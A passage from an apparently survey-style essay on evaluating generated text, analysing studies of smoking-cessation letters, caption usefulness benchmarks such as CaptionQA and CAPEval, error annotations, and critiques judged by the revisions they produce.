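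The 99.4% needs some care, though, because Chen and colleagues counted every full name as successful without asking anyone. When they did ask, participants answered "yes" for 91% of the program's expressions and 88% of the human ones, a much smaller gap. The question also contained the answer, so someone who reads "Does 'the school' refer to AWH Engineering College?" may agree without having been able to work it out alone.

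The number of successful references also had little to do with how clear a passage seemed. It explained less than 1% of the variation in clarity ratings, while the number of rewritings explained about 8%. Some rewritings had nothing to do with clarity. For example, participants changed "Elizabeth II" to "Charles III" because they knew that Britain had a new king.

Chen and colleagues call their method intrinsic because nobody outside the experiment needs to know what "the school" refers to. The method costs much less than a trial with real users and focuses raters on a specific job the text has to do.

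### Letters to smokers

*Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial of computer-generated letters meant to help people quit smoking. The researchers recruited 2,553 smokers through general practices in Aberdeen, Scotland, and everyone filled in a questionnaire about their smoking. For one group, a program used each person's answers to write a personal letter, choosing among passages about motivation, confidence and practical steps. A second group received a standard letter, which the researchers produced by giving the same program a blank questionnaire. The third group received only a note of thanks.

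Six months later, the researchers asked who had stopped smoking and checked the answers with saliva tests. Of the 154 people who said they had stopped, the researchers could confirm only 89.

| | Tailored letter | Standard letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed to have stopped | 3.5% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| Remembered getting a letter | 64% | 46% | 21% |
| Kept the letter | 29% | 19% | – |

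The tailored letters made more of an impression. People remembered them better and kept them more often, although they didn't find them more useful or relevant than the standard ones. An evaluation that stopped at memory would have favoured the tailored letters, but they didn't persuade more people to stop smoking. (The 21% who remembered a letter they had never received also show how unreliable such reports are.)

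The trial doesn't show that the standard letter was better. The difference of 0.9 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points, so tailoring could have helped slightly or done some harm. Lennox and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that 8% of people would stop smoking without a letter and 13% would stop with an effective one. At the lower rates they found, reliably detecting a difference of this size would take roughly 7,500 people in each group. Tailoring may also have had a smaller effect that the main measure didn't capture. Among heavy smokers who didn't stop, those who got a tailored letter were more likely than those who got no letter to have moved closer to trying to stop.

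*Lessons from a failure* (Reiter, Robertson and Osman, 2003) presents the program to other AI researchers as a negative result and notes that the field rarely publishes such results. Without a trial, the developers would have had good reason to think the program worked, because experts had devised its phrases and rules. But few researchers can recruit thousands of people to compare two versions of a text, and even this trial did not settle which version was better.

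### Summaries that readers understand

Testing whether readers understand a text takes fewer people than testing whether it changes their behaviour. *Translating Legalese* (2023) compared GPT-4's summaries of US court opinions with summaries by experts at Justia, a legal information website. People who read GPT-4's summaries were more likely to identify the court's decision correctly. They also found the summaries clearer, especially if they hadn't been to college.

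If we used the experts' summaries as references, GPT-4's summaries would score lower for their simpler wording, even though that wording may have helped readers. The comparison doesn't show that the wording helped, however, because the two kinds of summary could also differ in what they mentioned.

Language models' medical summaries for lay readers have also done well, but here the criteria were intrinsic. *ReLay* (2026) cites research in which these summaries were no worse than human ones on readability, informativeness and following guidelines. A patient could still misunderstand a summary they found readable.

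*Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023) compared 14 automatic metrics with how well people performed three tasks using summaries. Most of the metrics failed to reflect how useful the summaries were for classifying texts and judging their similarity. This agrees with Belz and Gatt's findings, even though summaries are longer than the texts they studied and closer to ordinary prose.

Intrinsic and extrinsic results don't always diverge. In *Extrinsic versus intrinsic evaluation of natural language generation for spoken dialogue systems*, Hastie, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues (2016) compared two versions of the component that puts a dialogue program's messages into words, and found significant differences between them on both kinds of measure. They note that tests within a complete working system are rare because they cost so much to set up for a single component.

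### When the reader is a program

Many captions now serve as input to other programs. A search engine can match a query with a picture's caption, and a language model that can't process images can use captions instead. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance examinations, gives captions to all 21 of the models it evaluates so that text-only models can take part. If a caption leaves out a number on a diagram, even a model that does well in the subject may answer incorrectly.

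Programs are easy to test at scale because they can answer thousands of questions. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, November 2025) uses them to measure how well a caption can replace its image. A vision-language model describes an image, then a second model answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. The test has 33,027 questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image. The images are ordinary photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots.

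The second model, Qwen2.5-72B, may choose "Cannot answer from the caption" on any question that isn't a yes-or-no question. If K is the number of other options, each question scores

1 for a correct answer

0 for a wrong answer

1/K + 0.05 for "cannot answer"

Someone who guesses at random among four options gets 0.25 on average, so admitting that the caption lacks the answer earns slightly more, 0.30. We can apply this to the photograph of the woman with two four-option questions, one about the colour of her shirt and one about the colour of her skirt. The reader should then score as follows:

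| Caption mentions | Shirt question | Skirt question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black shirt | 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Red skirt | 0.30 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Black shirt and red skirt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No clothes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Red shirt (false) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The two partial descriptions tie, and the false one scores lower than a description that leaves out the clothes altogether.

Yang and colleagues say that the rule favours less detailed captions over misleading ones, but it does so only when the captioning program has very low confidence. If the program assigns a 40% probability to the shirt being black, mentioning the colour scores 0.40 on average and leaving it out scores 0.30. The program therefore scores higher by including a detail that is more likely wrong than right. A blind reader who trusts the description would probably want the program to be much more confident before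 it included the colour. Subtracting points for wrong answers would raise the confidence a program needs before mentioning a detail improves its expected score.

Other tests deal with guessing differently. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) lets the answering model say "I don't know" and tells it not to use its own knowledge or clues in the question. It also has a model check the caption's statements against the image, because a caption can lead to correct answers on every question and still contain false statements that the questions don't cover. *You Only Look Multiple Times* (2026), which covers video captions, also runs the same questions without captions. If the answering model gets 35% right without captions and 60% with them, for example, the captions account for only 25 points. CaptionQA also controls for guessing, by removing questions that a text-only model could answer too often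 without seeing the image.

A text can be useful to a program without being good English. A program could answer both questions about the photograph from "Woman, shirt black, skirt red, building behind", but few people would call it a good caption. *You Only Look Multiple Times* guards against this by rating fluency separately, with the lowest mark, 1, for "a list of words or broken fragments". Researchers who want captions to serve both people and programs therefore can't judge them by the programs' answers alone.

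### How long a useful caption has to be

Yang and colleagues asked the captioning models for descriptions of different lengths and measured how many questions the reader then answered correctly.

| Instruction | Average length | Change in accuracy from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a very short caption" | 21 words | – |
| "Describe this image in detail" | 317 words | +33.8 points |
| Write "a very long and detailed caption" | 471 words | +0.35 points |

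The very short captions failed mostly because they left out information. For questions about where things were in ordinary photographs, the reader chose "cannot answer" 74% of the time. The longer captions helped most with documents and the text on shopping pages, where several categories gained 41 to 56 points. They helped less with scenes for robots, which gained 6 to 34 points.

The official score rises less than accuracy because short captions get so much credit for unanswerable questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, went from 53.8 to 79.0 when asked for a detailed description instead of a very short one.

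It's unclear how many words are enough, because Yang and colleagues tested no caption lengths between averages of 21 and 317 words. Most of the gain could come in the first 100 words. Asking for captions of 50, 100 and 200 words would show where the gain levels off. The extra 154 words in the longest captions added very little, but the models may have already described everything they could detect, even if the image contained more useful information.

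Longer text adds little work for the reading program, and CaptionQA doesn't penalize length. A person would need about two minutes to listen to 317 words at an ordinary speaking pace. The best length for a program may therefore be much too long for someone who only wants to know whether a photograph is worth a closer look.

Telling the models what to cover made the captions worse. In a fourth condition, Yang and colleagues listed the types of information that the questions were about and asked for a description that covered them. These captions were the longest, but accuracy was on average 10.8 points lower than with the long captions. GPT-5 mentioned each heading without giving much detail. However, a list of 15 to 22 headings is a clumsy way to explain a purpose, so the result may be weak evidence about the effect of a plain instruction such as "describe this skirt for someone who may want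 to buy it".

### What gets lost between image and caption

To measure how much information the captions lost, Yang and colleagues also let the captioning models answer the questions directly from the images. GPT-5 got nearly 98% right this way, and about nine percentage points less when the answers had to come from its captions. Accuracy fell by 9.2 to 16.4 points for the strongest commercial models. Among open models, the drop ranged from about 11 points for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to 32.4 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

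Models that answer questions about images almost equally well can differ greatly in how well they describe them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart when they could see the images, but 17.2 points apart when the reader had only their captions. Recognising a detail when asked about it is evidently easier than selecting it for a description. Replacing the images with GPT-5's captions lowered scores least for shopping pages (5.0 points) and most for scenes for robots (13.8 points), where it may be hard to foresee which details will matter.

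All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe what current ones can do. The size of the gap is also uncertain, for two reasons. First, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to check the questions, and a question went straight into the test if both gave the intended answer after seeing the image. Their high scores on images are therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose the questions. Second, a different model answers from the captions, and some of its wrong answers may come from its own mistakes rather than from missing information. Yang and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-72B for this because it was far faster than GPT-5 and only slightly less accurate. Having each model also answer from its own captions would separate these two sources of error.

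### Is the question list a hidden reference?

CaptionQA has no reference captions, but it still depends on a choice of what a useful caption contains. Its 69 categories of information were drawn up with help from GPT-5 and human experts, and three OpenAI models wrote questions for each category. A true and useful detail that no question covers adds nothing to a caption's score, just like a fact outside a pyramid. If the only question about the woman's photograph were the one about her shirt, the black-shirt caption would score 1 and the red-skirt caption 0.30, which would bring back the bias towards one valid choice of content.

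The number of questions in each category also determines how much that category counts toward the score. About 45% of the questions on scenes for robots concern perception, so a caption gains more from covering perception well than from explaining the robot's task. Nobody derived these proportions from how often a real robot needs each kind of information.

These choices affect which model comes out ahead. With long captions, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 85.6 on ordinary photographs and GLM-4.1V-9B scored 82.9. On documents, GLM-4.1V-9B led 88.3 to 86.1. Either model could rank first overall, depending on the proportion of each type of question in the pool.

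A question list is still less restrictive than a reference caption, because it specifies what a text should convey but not how to word it. Readers can also inspect the choices behind it. Someone who objects to the weight given to perception can see the categories and recalculate the results, whereas the writer of a reference caption seldom records why they mentioned the shirt.

The list can also change with the use. A shop could ask about fabric, length and pockets, while a service for blind readers could ask about faces and surroundings. Yang and colleagues estimate that adding a new subject area with about 150 images and 10,000 questions takes one day of an expert's time and $40 to $60 in fees for commercial models.

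CaptionQA's procedure limits how far this can go, because its checks send any question that the image can't answer to a person for repair or removal. The newspaper's caption therefore couldn't get credit for the mayor's name or the election result unless the photograph showed them. To credit those details, an editor would need to supply the facts of the story along with the image and allow questions about both.

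Even a list that is openly stated and adapted to a particular use may be a poor guide to what that use requires. Yang and colleagues based their categories on what they and their industry partners expected applications to need, and didn't test whether higher scores lead to better searches or more capable robots. The shop could test its list by choosing two captioning programs that score clearly differently on its questions and showing each program's descriptions to a randomly chosen group of customers. If customers who see the higher-scoring descriptions find suitable skirts faster and return fewer of them, the list has captured something they need. If they don't, the shop should change the questions, even if the captions answer them well.

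## Can error annotations be judged by how well they guide model development?

Developers read error annotations to decide what to fix next. Van Miltenburg and Elliott considered this use because their two annotators had agreed on only about half of the error labels, and comparing the two sets couldn't show whether either was good. The labels may still be valuable if they lead developers to changes that improve the program.

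### Repairing one type of error at a time

Van Miltenburg and Elliott estimated the value of such changes by making them by hand. They took the five most common types of error, apart from "generally unrelated", and corrected one type at a time without looking at the reference captions, leaving any other errors in place. Before any corrections, the program scored 17.8 on BLEU and 17.2 on Meteor, both out of 100. The table also gives the gain per 100 labelled errors.

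| Type of error | Errors labelled | BLEU gain | BLEU gain per 100 errors | Meteor gain | Meteor gain per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of clothing | 195 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Gender | 98 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| Activity | 168 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Type of clothing | 104 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Scene, event or location | 91 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

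A developer who wanted the largest total gain in BLEU would start by fixing clothing colours, although fixing gender errors brings the largest gain per error. The priorities change with Meteor, where fixing activities brings the largest total gain and fixing clothing colours brings the smallest gain per error.

The gains per error are probably a little low, because van Miltenburg and Elliott left some labelled errors in the text. When the program wrote "white shirt" for a checkered one, they didn't insert the pattern. They also skipped repairs that would have meant reordering the whole sentence. Other repairs changed more than the label suggests. For example, they changed "A man in a suit is holding a sign" to "A man in a suit is talking", because he wasn't holding anything and the sentence needed a new verb.

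They kept the repairs small because letting an editor rewrite everything would mostly measure how well a person describes photographs, rather than what the program would gain from fixing one weakness. For the same reason, they didn't test all the corrections together. The five gains add up to 3.0 BLEU points, but the combined gain could be larger because their version of BLEU counts sequences of up to four words. If "man" and "red" are both wrong in "a man in a red shirt", the sequence "man in a red" can match a correct reference only after both repairs. About 40% of the inaccurate descriptions had more than one type of error.

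The experiment also left out the most common label, "generally unrelated", which gives a developer no particular repair to try.

### A correct repair can lower the score

Van Miltenburg and Elliott wanted an extrinsic test, but they measured the gain by overlap with references, which brings back the original problem. If the black-shirt sentence is the only reference, changing "red shirt" to "black shirt" raises the share of matching words from 12/13 to 13/13, while changing it to "red skirt", which is equally correct, lowers the share to 11/13. By this measure, the label "colour of clothing" is helpful and the label "type of clothing" is harmful.

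Having several references makes this less likely, but it may still have affected the ranking of error types. There are few common words for a person's gender, and most captions of a person contain one. A location may be a street, a sidewalk, a market or a city, and many captions don't mention it, so a correct repair will often match none of the references. This would explain why gender has the highest BLEU gain per error and scene the lowest. Position in the sentence could also explain it, because the program often began with phrases such as "a man in a", where one wrong word stops several word sequences from matching. People who can see the photographs could settle the matter by rating how much each repair improves the description.

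Even a better measure of improvement would show only how much a perfect fix could help, since nobody built an improved program. Van Miltenburg and Elliott suggest adding dedicated modules to detect colours, actions or gender. A real module would make mistakes of its own, and one for actions might take far more work to build than one for colours. Developers need to know how much work each module would take before they can choose what to fix first.

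The experiment's largest gap is that it doesn't resolve the annotator disagreement that prompted it. Van Miltenburg and Elliott took the error counts from one annotator and didn't test how useful the second annotator's labels were. The experiment suggests that one careful set of labels can identify worthwhile improvements, but it can't show that a different careful set would have done equally well.

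### Giving developers different labels

A direct test would give developers different annotations of the same program's output, with the same time and computing budget, and compare the programs they build. *Coding agents*, language models that can write, run and test code, make this much more practical, because a researcher can start many of them from identical copies of a captioning program. Each agent would receive one of these:

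- one annotator's error labels
- the other annotator's labels for the same descriptions
- a shuffled set, in which each label belongs to some other description
- only the verdict that each description is accurate or inaccurate.

People who don't know what each agent received would then check the new programs' descriptions of new photographs. If both annotators' labels led to equally good programs, and better ones than the bare verdicts did, their disagreement would have done no harm. If the shuffled labels worked just as well, the agents would have needed only the number of errors of each type. Several agents would have to work with each set, because two agents given the same labels may build programs of different quality.

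The closest experiments vary how much information the feedback contains but don't vary whose judgment it reflects. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent rewrite the program that decides what information a language model sees during a task, while the model stayed the same. In a text-classification test, the agent received one of three kinds of feedback on earlier versions of the program.

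| Feedback | Median accuracy of new versions | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and model-written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Scores and full records of each run | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Like an error label, a summary gives the developer someone else's account of what happened. Here, adding summaries to the scores helped very little, while the full records helped a great deal. *MoMHa* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with best accuracies of 41.0% for scores, 34.9% with summaries and 57.0% with full records. The paper suggests that summaries hide which step of a long process caused a failure.

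Annotations may still be useful to developers. The summaries came from models, and careful human labels might preserve more of what matters. In *JET* (2026), written diagnoses helped somewhat when a model rewrote an agent's program. The average reward on new tasks was 0.687 with the diagnoses and 0.661 with scores alone.

In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested annotations closer to the labels of 2017. They collected 270 failed runs by agents that operated computers or acted in simulated physical environments. A coarse annotation recorded where the decisive error began and what kind it was. A fine one added the evidence for this diagnosis and the steps by which the error led to failure. In one run, an agent misread a grade B as an A at step 26, so at step 75 it applied a full allowance instead of 80%.

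Five models then used each kind of annotation to recover from the failures. They succeeded in 30.89% of cases with the coarse annotations and 31.93% with the fine ones, or 14 more in 1,350 cases. With the extra detail, one model's success rate rose by 3.33 percentage points and another's fell by 0.74. The detail raised the success rate by 2.48 points where the diagnosis depended on an image and lowered it by 0.64 where text was enough.

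Two people labelled each run independently, but Zhao and colleagues settled the annotators' disagreements before the recovery test. Testing the two original sets of labels as well would have come close to answering the question from 2017. That question is still open for agents, since *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labels for the decisive step as costly and often ambiguous. Recovering from one failed run is also easier than improving a program so that it makes fewer errors in future.

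An annotation can be too specific. *LEAF* (2026) gave agents controlling robots another attempt at eight tasks they had failed. When Claude Opus 5.5 was told the physical cause of the failure, it recovered 93.3% of the time. When it was also given a repair that had worked in simulation, the rate fell to 83.3%. Judging from the logs, the agents seem to have followed the prescribed movements mechanically and adjusted less when something shifted. With only eight tasks, the size of the drop is uncertain.

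### Critiques judged by revision

A written critique is an error annotation without a fixed list of labels. It may identify a fault, explain it or propose a change, and two good critiques of the same text may have little in common. *EnGRICH* (2026) acknowledges that comparing critiques with references doesn't fully show whether anyone can act on the critiques, so it also tests the revisions based on them.

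The simplest version of this test gives a critique to a *reviser*, a person or model that rewrites the text, and checks the result. But the reviser might have fixed the text anyway. We can therefore define

usefulness = P(success after revision with the critique) − P(success after revision without it)

where P is a probability. Suppose a reviser who can see the photographs receives 100 false captions. Without critiques, it makes 40 of them true. With critiques, it makes 65 true. The usefulness is 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25, whereas counting only the final successes would credit the critiques with all 65.

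This definition works well for the red shirt example. The shirt is black and the red garment is a skirt, so a critique may identify either the color or the garment as the error. If both critiques lead to a true caption equally often, they are equally useful, and nobody has to decide which error the program "really" made. However, the test of success must accept both corrected captions, so it can't rely on a single reference.

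In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that counts a critique as good if it leads to a correct answer. They were dissatisfied with an earlier benchmark that checked only whether a critic correctly called a solution right or wrong. People who examined such critiques found that about a third of those with the correct verdict were poor, since a critic can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason.

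RealCritic has 2,093 solutions to problems from eight collections, mostly in mathematics and science, and about half of the solutions are correct. A model critiques each solution and then writes a corrected answer. The benchmark compares the share of correct answers with 50%, roughly what a model would get by leaving every solution unchanged. Of the six models tested, all long outdated, o1-mini did best with 65.6%, and GPT-4o reached 55.1%.

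On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o got 84.6% right after critiquing other models' solutions, 34.6 points above the baseline. It got 94.9% right when it solved the same kind of problem from scratch. Five of the six models, including GPT-4o, did worse after critiquing than when working alone. Much of the apparent gain must therefore come from the models' ability to solve the problems. Tang and colleagues tried to stop models from ignoring the given solution and starting afresh, but a model can use the same ability while revising. They did not test how well models revise the same solutions without a critique, which would help show how much the critique itself adds.

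Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) included that comparison in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, a study of open-ended writing, where many different answers can be good. A small model, Qwen3-8B, revised the same texts under four conditions, and a separate evaluator scored the results. The original texts averaged 72.33.

| What the reviser received | Average gain |
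|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| A critique of the text itself | 2.78 |

When measured with average scores instead of success rates, the matching critiques had a usefulness of 2.78 − 0.97 = 1.81. About a third of the improvement after a matching critique would have happened without it. Critiques of the wrong text had a usefulness of −0.42, so the benefit came from the critiques' content.

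Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, made the same comparison for coding agents on 129 tasks taken from real users' requests. After a first attempt, each agent received either the original request again or instructions based on a diagnosis of its work. Both revisions started from the same files. Across 19 combinations of model and agent software, scores rose by an average of about 4.3 points without a diagnosis and 10.1 points with one. The difference between the two gains ranged from 2.95 to 13.50 points.

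The rubric used to produce the diagnoses was also used to score the revisions, however, so part of the gain may come from telling agents the judge's criteria. In a separate check, the automated judge's grades had an average kappa of only 0.17 with the grades that people had agreed on. Some repairs clearly did more than raise the judge's scores. One login service that wouldn't compile before the revision compiled afterwards and answered requests. Running tests that the diagnosing models had never seen would show how common such repairs were.

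### How the reviser affects the result

Measuring usefulness against an unaided revision removes the successes a reviser would have had anyway, but it doesn't make the reviser irrelevant. The same critiques could produce these results with three revisers:

| Reviser | Success without critiques | Success with critiques | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 12% | 0.02 |
| Average | 40% | 65% | 0.25 |
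| Strong | 85% | 90% | 0.05 |

A critique adds little when the reviser is too weak to carry out its advice or strong enough to seldom need it. If a reviser succeeds 85% of the time without a critique, a critique can raise that rate by at most 15 percentage points. Scores are therefore comparable only between critiques that the same reviser used on the same texts.

Benchmarks in which one model writes both the critique and the correction can't measure the two skills separately. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) gives the critique to a separate model to revise from, so researchers can change the critic while keeping the reviser fixed. Kim and colleagues did this, and also changed the reviser while keeping the critic fixed.

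Replacing a critic with a larger one raised a judge's ratings of the critiques, but the texts improved only slightly more. With Qwen3-8B as the reviser, moving from an 8-billion-parameter critic to a 32-billion-parameter one raised the critique rating by 0.13 and the improvement in the texts by 0.09, on ten-point scales. The reviser also followed the larger critic's advice less closely. For a martial-arts story, the smaller critic recommended a rival and a stronger mentor, and the reviser added both. The larger critic recommended coordinated changes to the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. Its critique got the higher rating, but the reviser carried out only isolated parts of it.

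Replacing the reviser made more difference. With identical texts and critiques, a 32-billion-parameter reviser improved the texts by 0.31 points more than the 8-billion-parameter one. Kim and colleagues conclude that a critique's usefulness depends on who uses it. The larger model followed the advice more closely, which supports their conclusion. But the comparison included no revisions made without a critique, and a larger model would probably have improved the texts more even without one, so some of the 0.31 points may have nothing to do with the critiques.

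A poor critique can lead a capable model to make its answer worse. In *CompassJudger-2* (2025), several models revised their answers using critiques from two judge models. All of them improved with one judge's critiques, but often got worse with the other's.

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, show that the choice of reviser can also change which repair looks best. They studied agents that had failed at a task and could retry it with one action replaced. They measure a repair by the probability of success with the new action minus the probability of success with the original one, when the same agent carries out the rest of the task. This measure has the same form as the definition of usefulness above.

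One of their test environments is ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text. In one failed run, the best repair for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was to go to the fridge at the start. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, already succeeded from that point without help, so that repair didn't help it. Its best repair was to go to the fridge at step 20.

Across 60 failures in ALFWorld, Liao and Liang chose repairs for a small model by trying out each candidate several times. Choosing based on a larger model's attempts instead of the small model's own lowered the small model's success probability by 0.25. Even 20 attempts by the larger model were no more useful than two by the small one. The size of the loss depends on the task, since it was only 0.07 in reward in a simulated online shop.

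Training the small model changed which repairs it needed. Liao and Liang trained it for one round on repairs that had worked, then used the new version's attempts to choose repairs for the old one. This lowered the old version's success probability by 0.55 to 0.60, because the choice between repairs mattered greatly for the old version but little for the new one. They recommend that labels based on successful repairs include the name and training version of the model that carried out the repairs.

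## Can descriptions be judged by the models trained on them?

Error labels and critiques improve a program only if someone acts on them. Captions can have a more direct effect, because developers train vision-language models and image generators on millions of them. Developers can judge captions written for this purpose by training a model on them and testing it. Nobody has to decide whether a caption should mention the woman's black shirt or her red skirt, since either caption is good if models learn well from captions like it.

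A controlled comparison changes nothing but the captions:

1. Several captioning programs, or *captioners*, describe the same images.
2. Researchers train one model on each captioner's output, with the same architecture and settings every time.
3. All the trained models take the same tests.

The images have to stay the same because collections with different captions usually have different images too. *CapRL++* (2026) first compares whole collections, then repeats the test with the images held fixed. The model trained on its captions still beat the alternatives by more than 2%, so better images can't fully explain the advantage. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same design to video and changes the captions in only one of three training stages.

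Judging captions by the models trained on them can contradict scores based on likeness to human captions, such as CIDEr. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) tested two captioners with and without extra training on the human-written COCO captions. Without it, they had very poor CIDEr scores, but a model trained on their captions classified photographs better. The captioners with extra training were more useful for retrieval, which means matching photographs with captions. Choosing captioners by CIDEr would therefore have worked for retrieval but not for classification.

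### Coverage and precision

A comparison of trained models identifies the more useful captions without explaining why they are useful. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, looked for an explanation by measuring how much a caption mentions separately from how much of that is right. An annotator wrote a long description of each of 300 images, and annotators then split the descriptions into checklists averaging about 50 facts. A model judge reads a caption without seeing the image and marks each fact on the list as right, wrong or not mentioned. The two scores are

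coverage = 100 × (right + wrong) ÷ all facts on the list

precision = 100 × right ÷ (right + wrong)

If a caption gets 40 of 100 listed facts right, gets 10 wrong and leaves out 50, its precision is 80% and its coverage is 50%, because wrong mentions count as covered. Correcting or deleting the 10 errors would raise precision to 100%, but correcting them would leave coverage at 50% while deleting them would lower it to 40%.

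The photograph of the woman might have a list of four facts: a woman, a black shirt, a red skirt and a building.

| Description | Right | Wrong | Not mentioned | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black shirt | 3 | 0 | 1 | 75 | 100 |
| Red skirt | 3 | 0 | 1 | 75 | 100 |
| Red shirt | 2 | 1 | 1 | 75 | 67 |

The two true descriptions tie on both measures, and only precision identifies the false one.

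Liu and colleagues describe precision as the share of all claims in a caption that are correct, but their formula covers only facts on the list. If a caption said the woman wore a blue hat and the photograph showed no hat, neither score would change unless the list had an item about hats.

Each list also depends on what one writer chose to include. The paper prints one example in full, an image of an amusement park with a 545-word description and a list of 56 items. Nine of the items describe a person standing by a pool in the bottom right corner, and the person's coat, headscarf and facing direction are each listed twice. A caption that omits this person loses about a sixth of the available coverage.

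### Ten captioners, forty trained models

Liu and colleagues compared ten captioners from four model families. Each captioned the same 1.2 million images, and the researchers used these captions to train two vision-language models. One combined the image encoder CLIP with the language model Vicuna-7B, and the other combined SigLIP with Qwen3-4B. Every training run also included the same 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. They then evaluated the trained models on 16 tests of image understanding.

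For image generation, the researchers further trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 50,000 of the images and Qwen-Image on 100,000. Three tests measured how well the generated pictures matched their prompts. The researchers trained four models for each captioner, 40 in total. The last two columns below show the average scores of the two models of each kind, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Captioner | Coverage | Precision | Understanding | Generation |
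|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.5 | 86.1 | 60.2 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.2 | 83.5 | 60.9 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62.0 | 85.4 | 61.0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.2 | 81.1 | 60.8 | 72.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.6 | 77.7 | 58.8 | 71.8 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 48.3 | 65.2 | 58.5 | 70.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.5 | 72.6 | 57.3 | 71.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 45.0 | 73.5 | 57.5 | 71.6 |
| LLaVA-OV-4B | 43.5 | 45.1 | 58.3 | 65.4 |
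| LLaVA-OV-8B | 41.2 | 50.4 | 59.2 | 65.6 |

To separate the effects of coverage and precision, Liu and colleagues fitted this equation to the ten scores for each kind of trained model:

score = a + b × coverage + c × precision

For understanding, the coverage coefficient b was 0.118 with SigLIP (p = 0.026) and 0.215 with CLIP (p = 0.047). A p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least this far from zero if there were no real relationship. Among captioners with equal precision, ten more points of coverage went with an understanding score about 1.2 points higher with SigLIP and 2.2 with CLIP. Precision had no significant effect on understanding.

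For generation, by contrast, precision had a significant effect and coverage did not. The coefficient for precision was 0.189 with Stable Diffusion and 0.235 with Qwen-Image, with p-values below 0.001. Liu and colleagues also say that precision dominates in tests of whether a model describes things that aren't there, but the evidence for this is weak because the p-value for precision in those tests was 0.124.

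### The small captioner that taught better

Surprisingly, captions from the 1-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 led to a higher average understanding score (58.5) than captions from the 8-billion-parameter version (57.3). Liu and colleagues link this to the smaller captioner's higher coverage (48.3 against 46.5).

Coverage includes errors, so multiplying it by precision gives the number of facts each captioner got right. Out of every 100 facts, the small captioner got about 31 right and 17 wrong, while the larger one got about 34 right and 13 wrong. The small captioner therefore leads in coverage only because it made more mistakes. Its descriptions might have taught the models to pay attention to more parts of a picture, even when they described those parts wrongly, but the experiment doesn't test this.

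The advantage also appeared in only one of the two vision-language models. With CLIP, the small captioner led 52.7 to 49.3, but with SigLIP it trailed 64.2 to 65.2. Most of the gap with CLIP comes from three of the 16 tests. Liu and colleagues report one result for each captioner and model, so readers can't tell how much a repeat run would have changed the scores.

### What the ten captioners can establish

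Each of the four equations is based on only ten data points, and captioners from the same family are likely to resemble each other in style and training. The captioners weren't chosen to vary coverage and precision independently. Those that mentioned more tended to make fewer mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.81 between coverage and precision, so the data provide little basis for separating the effects of the two.

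The two LLaVA-OneVision captioners strongly affect the fit. Their precision is about 50 or lower, while every other captioner's is above 65, and their generation scores are far below the rest. Refitting the equations to the published scores without them gives the following results.

| Trained model | Measure | Coefficient with ten captioners | Coefficient with eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP–Qwen3 | Coverage | 0.118 (p = 0.026) | 0.05 (p ≈ 0.4) |
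| CLIP–Vicuna | Coverage | 0.215 (p = 0.047) | 0.23 (p ≈ 0.11) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Precision | 0.189 (p < 0.001) | 0.16 (p ≈ 0.01) |
| Qwen-Image | Precision | 0.235 (p < 0.001) | 0.08 (p ≈ 0.14) |

Removing data makes any effect harder to detect, so the higher p-values alone don't refute the finding, but two of the coefficients also shrink by more than half. The evidence that precision helps Stable Diffusion is fairly robust, while the evidence that coverage helps understanding depends a lot on which captioners the study included. LLaVA-OV-8B, one of the excluded captioners, doesn't fit the coverage explanation well, because it had the lowest coverage but its captions led to better understanding than those of any InternVL captioner.

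The researchers also measured coverage and precision on different images from the ones whose captions they used for training. The 300 test images come from the web and from photographers, and some have very high resolution, so a captioner's errors on them may not be typical of its errors on the 1.2 million training images.

### Changing truth and detail separately

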